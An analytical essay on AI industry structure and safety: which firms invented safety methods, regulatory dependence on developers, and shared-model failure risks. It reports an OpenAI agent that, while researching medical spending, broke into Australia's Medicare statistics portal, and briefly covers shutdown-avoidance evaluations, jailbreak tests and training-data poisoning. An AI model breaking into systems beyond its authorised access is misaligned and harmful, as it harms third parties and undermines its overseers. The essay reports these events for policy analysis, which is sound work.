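Four methods have shaped how frontier developers try to make their models safe.

| Method | Who developed it | What they were at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Training from human feedback, 2017 | OpenAI and DeepMind | A new non-profit and Google's established AI laboratory |
| Constitutional AI, 2022 | Anthropic | An entrant without a public product |
| Dangerous-capability testing, 2022–23 | ARC Evals (now METR), working with OpenAI and Anthropic | A non-profit, with an incumbent and an entrant |
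| Responsible scaling policies, 2023 | ARC Evals and Anthropic | A non-profit and an entrant |

In training from human feedback, people compare two examples of a model's behavior and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the reward in training the first. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) used about 900 such comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. University researchers had already trained software on people's judgments, but this work made the approach practical for modern AI. The method began as safety research, but it also led to a much better product when OpenAI later applied it to language models. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of its ordinary 175-billion-parameter model.

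Constitutional AI replaces some of the human judgments used in training with a written list of principles. A model criticizes and rewrites its own answers according to the principles, then trains on the improved versions. It also chooses between pairs of answers, and its choices replace people's. *Constitutional AI* (Bai et al., 2022) reported that Anthropic could make a model less harmful this way without making it evasive. Anthropic was a year old when it began this work and did not release Claude until March 2023.

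The non-profit ARC Evals tested whether early versions of GPT-4 and Claude could gather money and computing power, copy themselves and avoid being shut down, and judged that they could not yet do so. It also helped develop the idea of a responsible scaling policy, in which a developer states in advance which dangerous abilities would require stronger safeguards. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Rivalry may have encouraged them, but the British government had also asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023.

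Constitutional AI, which Anthropic developed, is the best evidence that an entrant can bring a new safety method, but nobody knows whether it would have been developed without Anthropic. If a costly licensing rule had kept the company from starting in 2021, its founders might have stayed at OpenAI and developed the method there. Or they might have had too little freedom to do so, since disagreements about safety were part of why they left.

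ARC Evals never had to train a frontier model, so a rule that made training expensive would not have stopped it directly. But it did need developers to let it test their models. Entrants may therefore contribute to safety by giving outside researchers access to their models, as well as through their own inventions.

Four cases are too few to establish a pattern. If each method were equally likely to come mainly from an incumbent or from somebody else, somebody else would still produce at least three of the four 31% of the time. The cases are also connected. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei both worked on the 2017 paper. Christiano then founded the organization that housed ARC Evals, and Amodei co-founded Anthropic. The record might show what one small group of researchers achieved in several workplaces, and reveal little about new companies in general.

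Other examples favor incumbents. In December 2024 OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. In 2025 Anthropic, by then well established, published its constitutional classifiers, which screen conversations for dangerous requests. Both companies faced strong rivals at the time, so their work is not evidence of what an entrenched developer would do.

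### Newcomers with weaker safety records

Character.AI also began in 2021. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had built a chatbot at Google that the company was reluctant to release. Shazeer later complained that large companies saw too much brand risk in launching anything fun. Their start-up trained its own language models and let users talk for hours to AI characters, including some that acted as romantic partners. In 2024 a Florida mother sued the company after her 14-year-old son killed himself following months of such conversations. She alleged that it had marketed a dangerous product to children without adequate safeguards. Character.AI announced more protections for minors after the lawsuit, and late in 2025 it barred them from open-ended chats.

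Anthropic's founders left an established developer because they wanted more caution than it showed, while Character.AI's founders left one because they wanted less. Easy entry lets people act on either disagreement, so it should widen the range of safety practices without necessarily improving the average. The wider range is an advantage if others can copy the best newcomers and regulators can stop the worst.

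xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, is another newcomer with a poor record. In July 2025 its chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. The company released a new model days later without the safety report that its rivals usually published. DeepSeek's R1 did badly in a test by the technology company Cisco, which sent it 50 harmful requests designed to get around safeguards. R1 blocked none of them. But OpenAI's GPT-4o failed in 86% of cases and its o1-preview in 26%, so the gap between two models from one incumbent was much larger than the gap between GPT-4o and the newcomer's model.

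Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Safety vs. Performance*, give a reason why an entrant might succeed by being less safe. In their model, an incumbent and an entrant each choose how many training examples to label with the most useful answer and how many with the safest. Safety labels make the product somewhat less useful. A company damages its reputation if it has too many safety failures, and the limit is stricter for the incumbent because the public and regulators watch it more closely. Users choose whichever product performs better.

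The entrant can then win with much less data than the incumbent. The safety labels limit the incumbent's performance even if it has unlimited data, so the entrant can match it with a finite amount. The entrant's advantage grows with the incumbent's size. At a rate of improvement estimated from language models, there is a middle range in which, if the incumbent collects 16 times as much data as before, the entrant needs only about eight times as much as before.

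Entry becomes harder as the gap between the incumbent's and the entrant's safety limits narrows. The incumbent's stricter limit gives the entrant a potential advantage in performance. If the incumbent has unlimited data, halving that advantage multiplies the data the entrant needs by about eight, or by about 15 once the advantage is fairly small. Holding every developer to the same standard could therefore discourage entry even if compliance cost nothing. Stricter scrutiny of large companies would encourage entry, but Jagadeesan and colleagues warn that newcomers would exploit their weaker limits in a "race to the bottom for safety".

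The model leaves out the newcomer that critics of entrenchment hope for, one whose method makes a product safer without making it less useful. It also assumes that an entrant is less likely to be penalized for unsafe conduct because fewer people are watching. A regulator could reduce that advantage by holding every company to the same safety standard, and could pay part of small companies' testing costs. This would keep out companies that could compete only by being less safe, while making the standard easier to meet for companies that had less money.

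### Table saws, seat belts and credit ratings

The table saw is an example of established companies turning down a safer design. In 1999 Steve Gass, a patent lawyer with a doctorate in physics, invented a brake that stops a saw blade within about five milliseconds of touching skin. The blade carries a small electrical signal, and when contact with a body changes that signal, the brake pushes an aluminum block into the teeth. Gass offered the brake to the main toolmakers, but they declined to adopt it, so he and his partners founded SawStop and began selling their own saws in 2004.

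The toolmakers objected to the cost, the royalties and the risk that the brake would go off by mistake. They also had reason to worry that selling a safer saw would help injured customers argue that the older ones were defective. A newcomer with no older saws in use didn't have this worry. This is close to the replacement effect, except that the incumbents were held back partly by their existing liability and not only by their existing profits. An AI developer could face a similar problem if a new safety method drew attention to what its earlier models had done.

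After introducing a safety innovation as a newcomer, SawStop behaved much like an incumbent and limited how widely others could provide one. When Bosch released a saw with its own way of protecting fingers, SawStop enforced its patents, and Bosch stopped selling the saw in the United States.

Volvo is the usual counterexample to the idea that safety innovations come from newcomers. In 1959, after more than 30 years of making cars, it introduced the modern three-point seat belt, designed by its engineer Nils Bohlin, and let other carmakers use the patent for free. So an established company can invent an important safety device and share it. But Volvo wasn't entrenched, because it had many competitors and was small beside the American carmakers. We therefore can't infer from its example whether a carmaker with no rivals would have done the same.

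A stronger challenger can make an industry less careful, as happened in credit ratings. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) studied Fitch's growth into a serious rival of Standard & Poor's and Moody's from the mid-1990s. Where Fitch gained market share, the two incumbents' ratings became more generous, matched bond prices less closely, and predicted corporate defaults less accurately. Fitch was an old company, but its growth had much the same effect on the incumbents as a newcomer's would.

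The likely reason is that companies pay for ratings of their own debt. They prefer a high rating to an accurate one, and investors bear much of the loss when a rating is wrong. More competition gave these companies more agencies to choose from, and agencies that expected smaller future profits had less reason to protect their reputations. Some AI customers have similar incentives. A business that buys a model for automated marketing may prefer the one that refuses least, even if the people who receive the messages would prefer one that refuses more.

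*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) distinguishes accidents that hurt a company's customers from accidents that hurt everyone else. Competition can reduce the first kind if customers can tell which product is safer. It does much less to reduce the second, because the victims aren't customers who could switch to a safer product. SawStop could make money from safety because its customers were buying protection for their own fingers. A developer that found a way to stop its model from helping someone build a biological weapon would mostly be protecting people who pay it nothing.

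### Competition among companies that use a model

Businesses that build products on a model also benefit when it is safer, because they may be held responsible for its mistakes. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that sells access to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use its model to answer customers. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. It then bargains with each company over the price, and each company decides how much safety training to add. Accidents raise a company's costs, so a safer chatbot lets it take business from its rivals.

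Tsoy finds that competing companies spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, because each ignores the business it takes from the others. In his formulas, the extra spending depends on the number of companies and how similar their products are. If the products are moderately similar (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) and accident costs fall in proportion to the amount of safety data, two companies would each want about 15% more safety data than is best for the industry's profit, and four would each want about 41% more.

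But more competitors do not always make a product safer. In the same example, each of the four companies wants about 12% less safety data than each of the two did. The industry's preferred amount falls even faster, because each company has fewer sales from which to recover the cost. Competing companies can therefore spend more on safety data than they would as a cartel, while each product is still less safe than it was with fewer competitors.

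A provider of safety data may spend too little on collecting it because its customers get part of the benefit. Suppose the provider charges subscriptions and bargaining gives it half of the gain from a safer model. If the value of the data grows with the square root of the amount collected, the provider may collect only about a quarter of the amount that would be best for the industry. Its customers would be better off paying it to collect more, but they don't reach that agreement when each negotiates separately. The provider's incentive grows with the number of companies it serves, since one improvement helps them all.

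These results support competition among businesses that use AI more strongly than they support having more frontier developers. Tsoy's main model has only one provider, so it does not cover entry at the frontier. It also excludes catastrophic risks and deals with ordinary mistakes, such as a chatbot giving bad legal advice. Hundreds of travel agencies could compete hard to avoid such mistakes even if one entrenched provider supplied them all.

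Having more frontier developers could reduce some kinds of safety research. Suppose a new method costs $50 million to develop and would save a developer $1 per customer in accident costs. A sole developer with 100 million customers would save $100 million, so it would pay for the research. If four developers had 25 million customers each, each would save only $25 million, too little to justify paying for the research alone. Each would also hope that another would pay and publish the result. Trout finds the same problem in the wider economic literature on safety research with large upfront costs, though the evidence is mixed. One study found that more concentrated industries invested more in controlling pollution, but later work contradicted it.

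Developers could share the cost of safety research instead of merging. American car insurers jointly fund an institute that rates how well cars protect people in crashes and helps develop safety technology. Insurers can do this more easily than competing carmakers because they save money on claims whichever manufacturer sells the car. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, proposes a similar role for a specialized insurer of frontier developers. It could pay for research that no single developer would fund. But it would not replace an entrant with a different idea about how to build a model, and it would still need to persuade developers to adopt its findings. SawStop, for example, had a working brake for years before most toolmakers showed any interest in selling one.

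## How regulators come to depend on the firms they oversee

A government can order a developer to adopt a safety method that the developer would not choose, but the order works only if the developer expects a penalty for ignoring it. A regulator may need the companies it oversees for information about their models and accidents, access to test those models, people who understand the technology, and the AI that the government uses. Each kind of dependence makes a penalty harder to impose or easier to escape. Some kinds get much worse when few developers remain, while others hardly change.

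### What capture is

The economist George Stigler set out the classic theory of regulatory capture in 1971, arguing that industries often want to be regulated. He concluded that regulation "is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson 2026, *Law Proofing the Future*). One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new company start a major American airline since the board's creation in 1938.

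Companies tend to win contests over regulation because they each gain a lot while everyone else loses a little. Suppose a rule that keeps newcomers out costs each of 200 million customers $3 a year. Hardly any customers would fight the rule over $3, but three incumbents splitting the $600 million would gain $200 million each, so any of them would pay for a $20 million lobbying campaign alone. If sixty companies split the same gain, each would get $10 million, and none would pay for the campaign unless others joined in. Entrenchment therefore makes regulatory capture easier, and can also result from it.

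*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, defines capture more broadly, as industry influence that produces a policy against the public interest. The definition covers lobbying for weak rules or none, but not persuading officials to adopt a good rule. That exclusion matters in AI because officials often need the industry's technical advice.

A regulator can depend on a company without being captured by it. An honest official whom nobody has lobbied may still be afraid to suspend a company that hospitals rely on.

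### What experts in AI policy saw

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues carried out 17 interviews about how companies were influencing American AI policy. They spoke to current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and other civil society groups, but approached nobody working for a developer of general-purpose AI. These were the most common answers.

| Channel | How it works | Interviews, out of 17 |
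|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies influence which problems officials work on | 15 |
| Advocacy | Companies lobby officials directly | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies influence researchers whom officials consult | 10 |
| Information management | Companies control what officials learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Officials defer to prestigious companies and people | 7 |
| Media capture | Companies influence the coverage officials read | 7 |

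Most of the experts did not think industry had already captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence it had. Most also feared weak rules, or no rules, more than the strict licensing that Stigler's theory would predict. These views are evidence against treating every cost-raising rule as a plot by incumbents.

The study records opinions from early 2024, and its counts may partly reflect the interview method, since Wei and colleagues showed people a list of possible channels before asking which ones mattered. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a newer study by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, describes 249 cases that fit patterns of capture in 100 news articles about Europe's AI law and three international summits. These cases show that such complaints are common, but a news report of lobbying doesn't establish that the lobbying changed a rule.

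The philosopher Thomas Metcalf argued in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) that safety rules for AI are especially exposed to capture. Voters have trouble judging whether a rule works, because they can't see a catastrophe that a safety test prevented the way they can see holes in a road. Most people who could judge this work for the companies. Sincere campaigners can also give cover to companies with other motives. The R Street Institute applies the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory, named after the two groups that benefited from bans on Sunday alcohol sales, and casts advocates of AI safety as the Baptists.

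But the same features also make it easy for companies to weaken a safety rule, because few voters would notice that either. So Metcalf's argument is a reason to watch who writes the rules, but it doesn't show that having no rules would be safer or less useful to the industry.

### Information, and the Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an agent it was running internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute, then broke into the portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance.

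Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages released in parliament to reconstruct the incident. The break-in happened early on June 19, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by August 12, after a review of billions of agent runs. On September 10 the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff found the email the next day, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after it arrived. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patients' records.

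Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, met Sam Altman in September and said afterwards that Altman had not mentioned the breach. OpenAI has since said it should have shared its early findings sooner.

By the American calendar, 84 days passed between the break-in and the email. For the first 55 or so, OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done. It then waited about 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. A law requiring notice within three days of discovery would have shortened only the second delay, to three days at most. Shortening the first would require the company to monitor its agents better, or the agency to notice intruders itself.

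Australia's government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that one is to "consider" mandatory reporting with time limits. The government also plans AI safety legislation in 2027.

When a regulator depends on companies for information, its penalties are weaker because a company discounts a fine by its chance of being caught. Suppose skipping a safety test saves a company $100 million. If the regulator would find out half the time, the fine has to be more than $200 million to make skipping the test unprofitable on average. If it would find out one time in ten, the fine has to be more than $1 billion. A regulator that learns of accidents mainly from the companies also has a reason to go easy on those that report them, since a harsh fine could discourage others from reporting.

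Having more developers might help a regulator judge what companies say about their own costs, though it would not have helped Australia learn of the breach any sooner. If one developer claims that a test would take six months, the regulator can ask the others how long it takes them. The economist Andrei Shleifer called this method yardstick competition in 1985. As with evaluators' access, two or three honest comparisons may be enough.

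Dickinson would rely less on new regulation and more on courts applying general law. A court can order a company to hand over documents, and OpenAI already faces a class action over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. But nobody can sue over an accident they don't know about. Services Australia, for example, could not have gone to court over the Medicare breach until September 10.

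### Access for testing

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute test frontier models, sometimes before release. Neither can force a developer to hand over a model. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the American center's predecessor in August 2024. Giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that those three companies agreed in May 2026 to share early versions of their models. At the British government's AI summit in November 2023, leading companies promised access to their models, but Politico reported the following April that most had not yet provided access before release.

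An institute in this position has little to threaten a company with. If it publishes a damaging report and the developer ends the agreement, the institute loses access to one of the few models it exists to test, while the developer loses some goodwill. A careful developer still has reasons to cooperate, because the institute can offer the help of government scientists, who can check whether a model can reveal nuclear secrets that the company's own staff may not legally see.

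Outsiders can't easily judge these deals when the terms are secret. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that led to a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. By September the government had not published the framework, and the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to release it. Without the text, the public can't tell what officials offered the companies in return for access.

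Critics also object to industry's role in designing the tests. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* says that companies such as Scale AI set or helped to set many of the institutes' standards. Scale became an outside evaluator for the American institute in February 2025, and Meta bought 49% of Scale four months later.

The European Union depends less on goodwill because its AI Act gives it legal powers. The European Commission can demand documents, test a model, restrict its sale, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its power to fine these developers was due to begin in August 2026. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Developers who sign it promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved.

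OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both must still comply with the Act, but the Commission has to work harder to establish whether a company that hasn't signed is complying. A developer can also keep a product out of Europe, as Meta did in 2024 with models that could interpret images. The threat of withdrawal is more serious when only two other companies make anything comparable.

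### The White House Accord

The United States has chosen to rely on AI companies' promises. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page agreement that calls for four layers of controls and auditing. The government announced no way to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that it was very hard for an outsider to "get into these models" because they were so complex, according to Duball. In effect, he used the regulator's dependence on the companies to justify letting them police themselves.

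The deadlines came two months later, after a meeting between the companies and the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls in place and should aim to have had an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

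The companies will hire the auditors who check them, which raises the problems already described for private evaluators. But journalists and customers can check whether a company keeps a public promise with a date, and the Accord mentions possible future laws. A developer that missed the deadline would also be embarrassed if its five rivals met it.

### Expert staff, and what Boeing knew

Most American civil servants earn less than $200,000 a year, about half of what Anthropic has advertised for some entry-level jobs. Governments have still hired good people. Paul Christiano, who helped invent training from human feedback at OpenAI, became head of safety at the American AI Safety Institute in 2024. Britain's institute recruited from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

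People also move from government to AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025. Rishi Sunak, who set up Britain's institute as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in the same year. Neither move shows that they were lenient in office, but the prospect of a job can affect how officials behave. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. An official who hopes to work at a frontier company has much more to lose by offending one of them if there are only three than if there are twelve.

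The movement of staff between government and industry was not among the six most common channels of influence in the interviews by Wei and colleagues, possibly because there were hardly any AI regulators to recruit in early 2024.

A regulator that can't hire enough experts may let experts at the companies it oversees do its work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long allowed employees of aircraft manufacturers to certify parts of their own designs on its behalf. An FAA office with a few dozen staff oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees who took part. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after a new flight-control system repeatedly pushed their noses down, killing 346 people.

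Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the system. The pilots had learned that it could operate at lower speeds than the FAA believed, but didn't tell the officials who were deciding what training airline pilots would need. Those officials then left the system out of their report. The FAA had no good way to discover what Boeing's staff had withheld.

The case is also evidence about how dependence affects penalties, since Boeing and Airbus make nearly all large airliners. Officials were evidently more willing to ground one model than to risk crippling Boeing. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, though only after China and the European Union had done so. Prosecutors agreed in 2021 to defer a fraud charge against the company as part of a $2.5 billion settlement, decided in 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement, and then negotiated another deal that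 avoided a conviction. A judge dismissed the case at their request in November 2025. Prosecutors may have had several reasons, but a conviction could have endangered Boeing's government contracts, and the Defense Department can't easily replace Boeing.

### When the government needs the service

Suspension is among the harshest penalties a regulator can threaten. If three developers supply a country's AI in equal shares, suspending one removes a third of the supply, compared with a twelfth if there are twelve. The other developers can make up some of the loss. The table is based on the assumption that each has enough spare computing power to serve 10% more demand than it does now.

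| Equal suppliers | Supply lost when one is suspended | What the others can add | Remaining shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33.3% | 6.7% | 26.7% |
| 6 | 16.7% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 12 | 8.3% | 9.2% | None |

If a market has three suppliers and a regulator suspends one, more than a quarter of demand goes unmet. The regulator will hear from hospitals, banks and other parts of the government within hours, and the developer knows this. Markets with more suppliers can have the same problem, because customers can't always switch quickly. A tax office that has built its software around one model loses all of its AI if that model goes offline, even if the market has twelve suppliers.

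Governments are becoming large customers of frontier AI companies. In 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Basu reports that Trump launched America.gov, an AI-powered entrance to federal services, on the day of the Accord.

The June order against Anthropic showed that dependence has not yet made the American government afraid to act. But the order covered only two models, left rivals' models running, and lasted less than three weeks.

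### Who needed whom in the defense dispute

In February 2026, the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk over the company's limits on military use of Claude. The designation has led to two differing court rulings, and the dispute isn't over.

On August 27 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down one version of the designation as unlawful retaliation. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that she left the department free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier, but not to tell military contractors to end unrelated business with Anthropic. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld, two to one, a separate designation under a different law. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that this ruling lets the department keep removing Claude from its systems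 and bar it from defense work. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree.

The department depended on Anthropic to some extent. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had allowed up to six months for the switch to other suppliers, and Anthropic's removal was apparently still going on after seven months. The appeals court's majority accepted that the department had reason to fear Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing military tasks. Any customer that can't inspect or change a model has a similar worry.

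The Pentagon mattered to Anthropic more as an authority than as a customer. Anthropic could afford to lose the contract, and its share of business spending on AI rose during the year. The greater danger was that the government would scare off other customers. In its petition, Anthropic argued that the appeals ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

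The department and Anthropic could each manage without the other, because the department had three other large suppliers and Anthropic had many other customers. If Anthropic had been the only frontier developer, the department would have had to accept its terms, take control of the company or do without the best AI. Competition therefore preserved the government's freedom to punish a supplier. That freedom may not have been good for safety, because a regulator strong enough to discipline a careless developer can also put pressure on a careful one, and in this case the government punished a company for keeping restrictions on its model.

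### Four auditors that nobody wanted to lose

The audit industry shows what can happen to enforcement when a large company disappears. In March 2002 American prosecutors charged Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, with obstructing justice by destroying documents. Clients left, a jury convicted the firm in June, and it gave up its right to audit public companies in August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. The firm's collapse left four big auditors instead of five, and in 2003 an American congressional watchdog found that those four audited companies accounting for 99% of all public companies' sales.

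Large companies had even fewer than four firms to choose from, because a firm may not audit a company for which it also does certain kinds of consulting. A bank that used one of the four as its auditor and two others for such consulting had only one left to switch to.

In 2005 prosecutors had a strong case against another of the four, KPMG. The firm had sold tax shelters that produced at least $11 billion in false losses for wealthy clients, and it admitted that its conduct was illegal. The Justice Department decided not to indict KPMG, which instead agreed to pay $456 million, restrict its tax business and accept an outside monitor. The attorney general, Alberto Gonzales, explained that convicting an organization can hurt innocent workers and even the national economy.

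The small number of big auditors was probably one reason prosecutors did not indict KPMG. They had also just seen an indictment destroy Arthur Andersen, whose conviction was then overturned. KPMG was still punished substantially, but it escaped the penalty that would have removed it from the market, and the other three big auditors could reasonably conclude that they would escape it too.

An AI regulator would have more options than those prosecutors. Clients have to leave an auditor once it is charged with a crime, because they are paying for an audit that others will trust. An AI developer sells a working product, so it could return from a month's suspension with most of its customers. A regulator may therefore be able to credibly threaten a short suspension even if nobody would believe a threat to close the company.

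### Whether a few large companies are easier to supervise

The usual reply to these worries is that a few large companies are cheaper to supervise than many small ones. A regulator's inspectors, like METR's evaluators, can spend more time on each developer when they have fewer to cover. The regulator can get to know each company well, and a large developer can afford a proper safety department for the inspectors to deal with.

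Canadian banking shows that regulators can control a concentrated industry. Six banks hold about 90% of the Canadian banking system's assets, and none of them failed in the 2008 financial crisis. In the United States, which had thousands of banks, more than 400 failed between 2008 and 2012. Canadian banks were also more cautious in their mortgage lending, so the number of banks may explain only a small part of the difference.

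Whether the reply works for AI depends on which penalty the regulator needs to use. In the made-up example below, inspectors catch more violations when there are only three developers, but officials are less willing to suspend one of them.

| | Three developers | Twelve developers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that inspectors catch a violation | 80% | 40% |
| Chance that officials then suspend the developer | 25% | 75% |
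| Chance that a violation leads to suspension | 20% | 30% |
| Chance that officials would impose a fine instead | 75% | 75% |
| Chance that a violation leads to a fine | 60% | 30% |

If suspension is the only serious penalty, the regulator does better with twelve developers than with three, even though it catches half as many violations. If it can impose large fines instead, it does much better with three, because a fine doesn't interrupt anyone's service. So a government that expects to have only a few developers should make sure its regulator can impose fines big enough to hurt them.

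However, a developer that has paid a fine can keep running a dangerous model, so the regulator also needs the power to stop a particular model without closing the company. That power is easiest to use before release, when no hospital or tax office relies on the new model yet and the old one still works. The regulator also has to know about the danger in time, and Australia did not.

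## Shared failures when many users rely on few models

A country can lose an AI model that its hospitals and tax offices rely on if a regulator suspends it, the developer's computers fail, an attacker tampers with it, or the developer withdraws it. A model can also keep running but make the same mistake for every user. Critics of entrenchment argue that all these dangers grow when most of the economy runs on two or three models. They are right about outages and withdrawals, but the argument is weaker for mistakes, because models from different companies often make the same ones.

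### How a failure spreads

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by 96 experts, defines a single point of failure as a part whose failure disrupts a larger system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes two ways this can happen. In a common-mode failure, a hospital and a bank fail together because they share the same flawed model. In a cascade, only the bank uses the model, but the hospital can't pay its suppliers once the bank is down. The hospital could avoid the common-mode failure by using a different model, but it would need a second bank to protect itself from the cascade.

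Vipra and Korinek describe three routes from a model to the businesses that build on it:

- Businesses inherit the model's errors. If a model has learned to predict demand from gender stereotypes, manufacturers that rely on it could all make too much of one product and too little of another, and might not notice until the goods failed to sell.
- The developer can deny access, as Anthropic did under government orders in June. A business built around the model may then have nothing to sell.
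- An attacker can poison the training data, planting material that changes how the model behaves. Versions that customers have adapted for their own use can carry the same fault.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a few models already underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, and that wider adoption has added possible points of failure. The 2025 edition found no established method for modeling how a failure would spread, so nobody can say with confidence how much damage one would do.

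According to *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has identified reliance on a few model and infrastructure providers as a possible risk to the whole financial system. A bank can plan to switch providers in an emergency, but it can't easily tell how many other banks have chosen the same backup.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. The update made CrowdStrike's software try to read a 21st piece of data when there were only 20, which crashed the computers. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. Hospitals postponed operations, and Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights over five days. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that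 America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion.

Those 8.5 million machines were less than 1% of all Windows computers, and CrowdStrike had less than a fifth of the market for its kind of software. A failure can therefore be very costly even in a market with many sellers, if one of them serves airlines and hospitals that have no backup. But competition limited the damage, because businesses that used other security software kept working. If every Windows computer had run CrowdStrike's program, the update could have crashed over a hundred times as many machines.

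An outage at an AI developer would probably be easier to repair. Most customers use models that run on the developer's or a cloud provider's computers, so the developer can restore an earlier version for everyone at once. But restoring the model would not undo what a faulty agent had already done, such as deleting records. A business that had replaced its staff with agents might also have nobody left to do the work by hand.

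CrowdStrike made the outage worse by sending the update to everyone at the same time. It has since adopted staged releases, in which a small group of customers receives an update first. An AI developer can protect its users the same way, even if it has no competitors.

### When everyone chooses the best model

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a region's harvest if every field contains the same crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that monoculture can do harm even when the algorithm works normally.

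In a simplified version of their argument, two companies are each hiring one person, and one applicant is outstanding. Each company's interviewers have a 50% chance of identifying her, independently of the other company's. A shared AI model has a 70% chance, but it gives both companies the same answer. The companies hire in random order, and a company that overlooks her or finds her already hired takes an ordinary applicant. The table shows a company's chance of hiring her.

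| | Rival uses interviewers | Rival uses the model |
|---|---|---|
| Company uses interviewers | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| Company uses the model | 52.5% | 35% |

Each company does better with the model whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each company's chance of hiring her then falls to 35%, from 37.5% when both used interviewers. The chance that either company hires her falls from 75% to 70%, because both companies miss her when the model fails to identify her. If the model identified her 80% of the time, both companies would be better off using it.

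Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate the human evaluators are, some more accurate shared algorithm will have this effect if two conditions hold. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best applicant, each ranking's first choice must be better, on average, than its second, which makes an independent second ranking worth having. Second, the company hiring second must do better when the company hiring first has used a less accurate ranking. Some standard models of ranking errors meet both conditions. In another, a second ranking has no advantage and monoculture does no harm.

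The losses in the examples are small. In one, the applicants hired are worth about 4% less in total when both companies use the algorithm. In another, with three companies, each company's result falls from 0.552 to 0.551. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it studies. The theorem is also a weak argument for having more AI developers, because employers might all still choose the same best model.

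### Rejected by every employer

Monoculture can harm individuals more than it worsens average outcomes. Suppose a qualified woman applies to five employers, and each employer's model has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting her. If the models err independently, the chance that all five reject her is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If all five employers use the same model and it gives each of them the same result, the chance is 20%. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) cites a finding that more than 60% of America's 100 largest companies used the same résumé-screening service.

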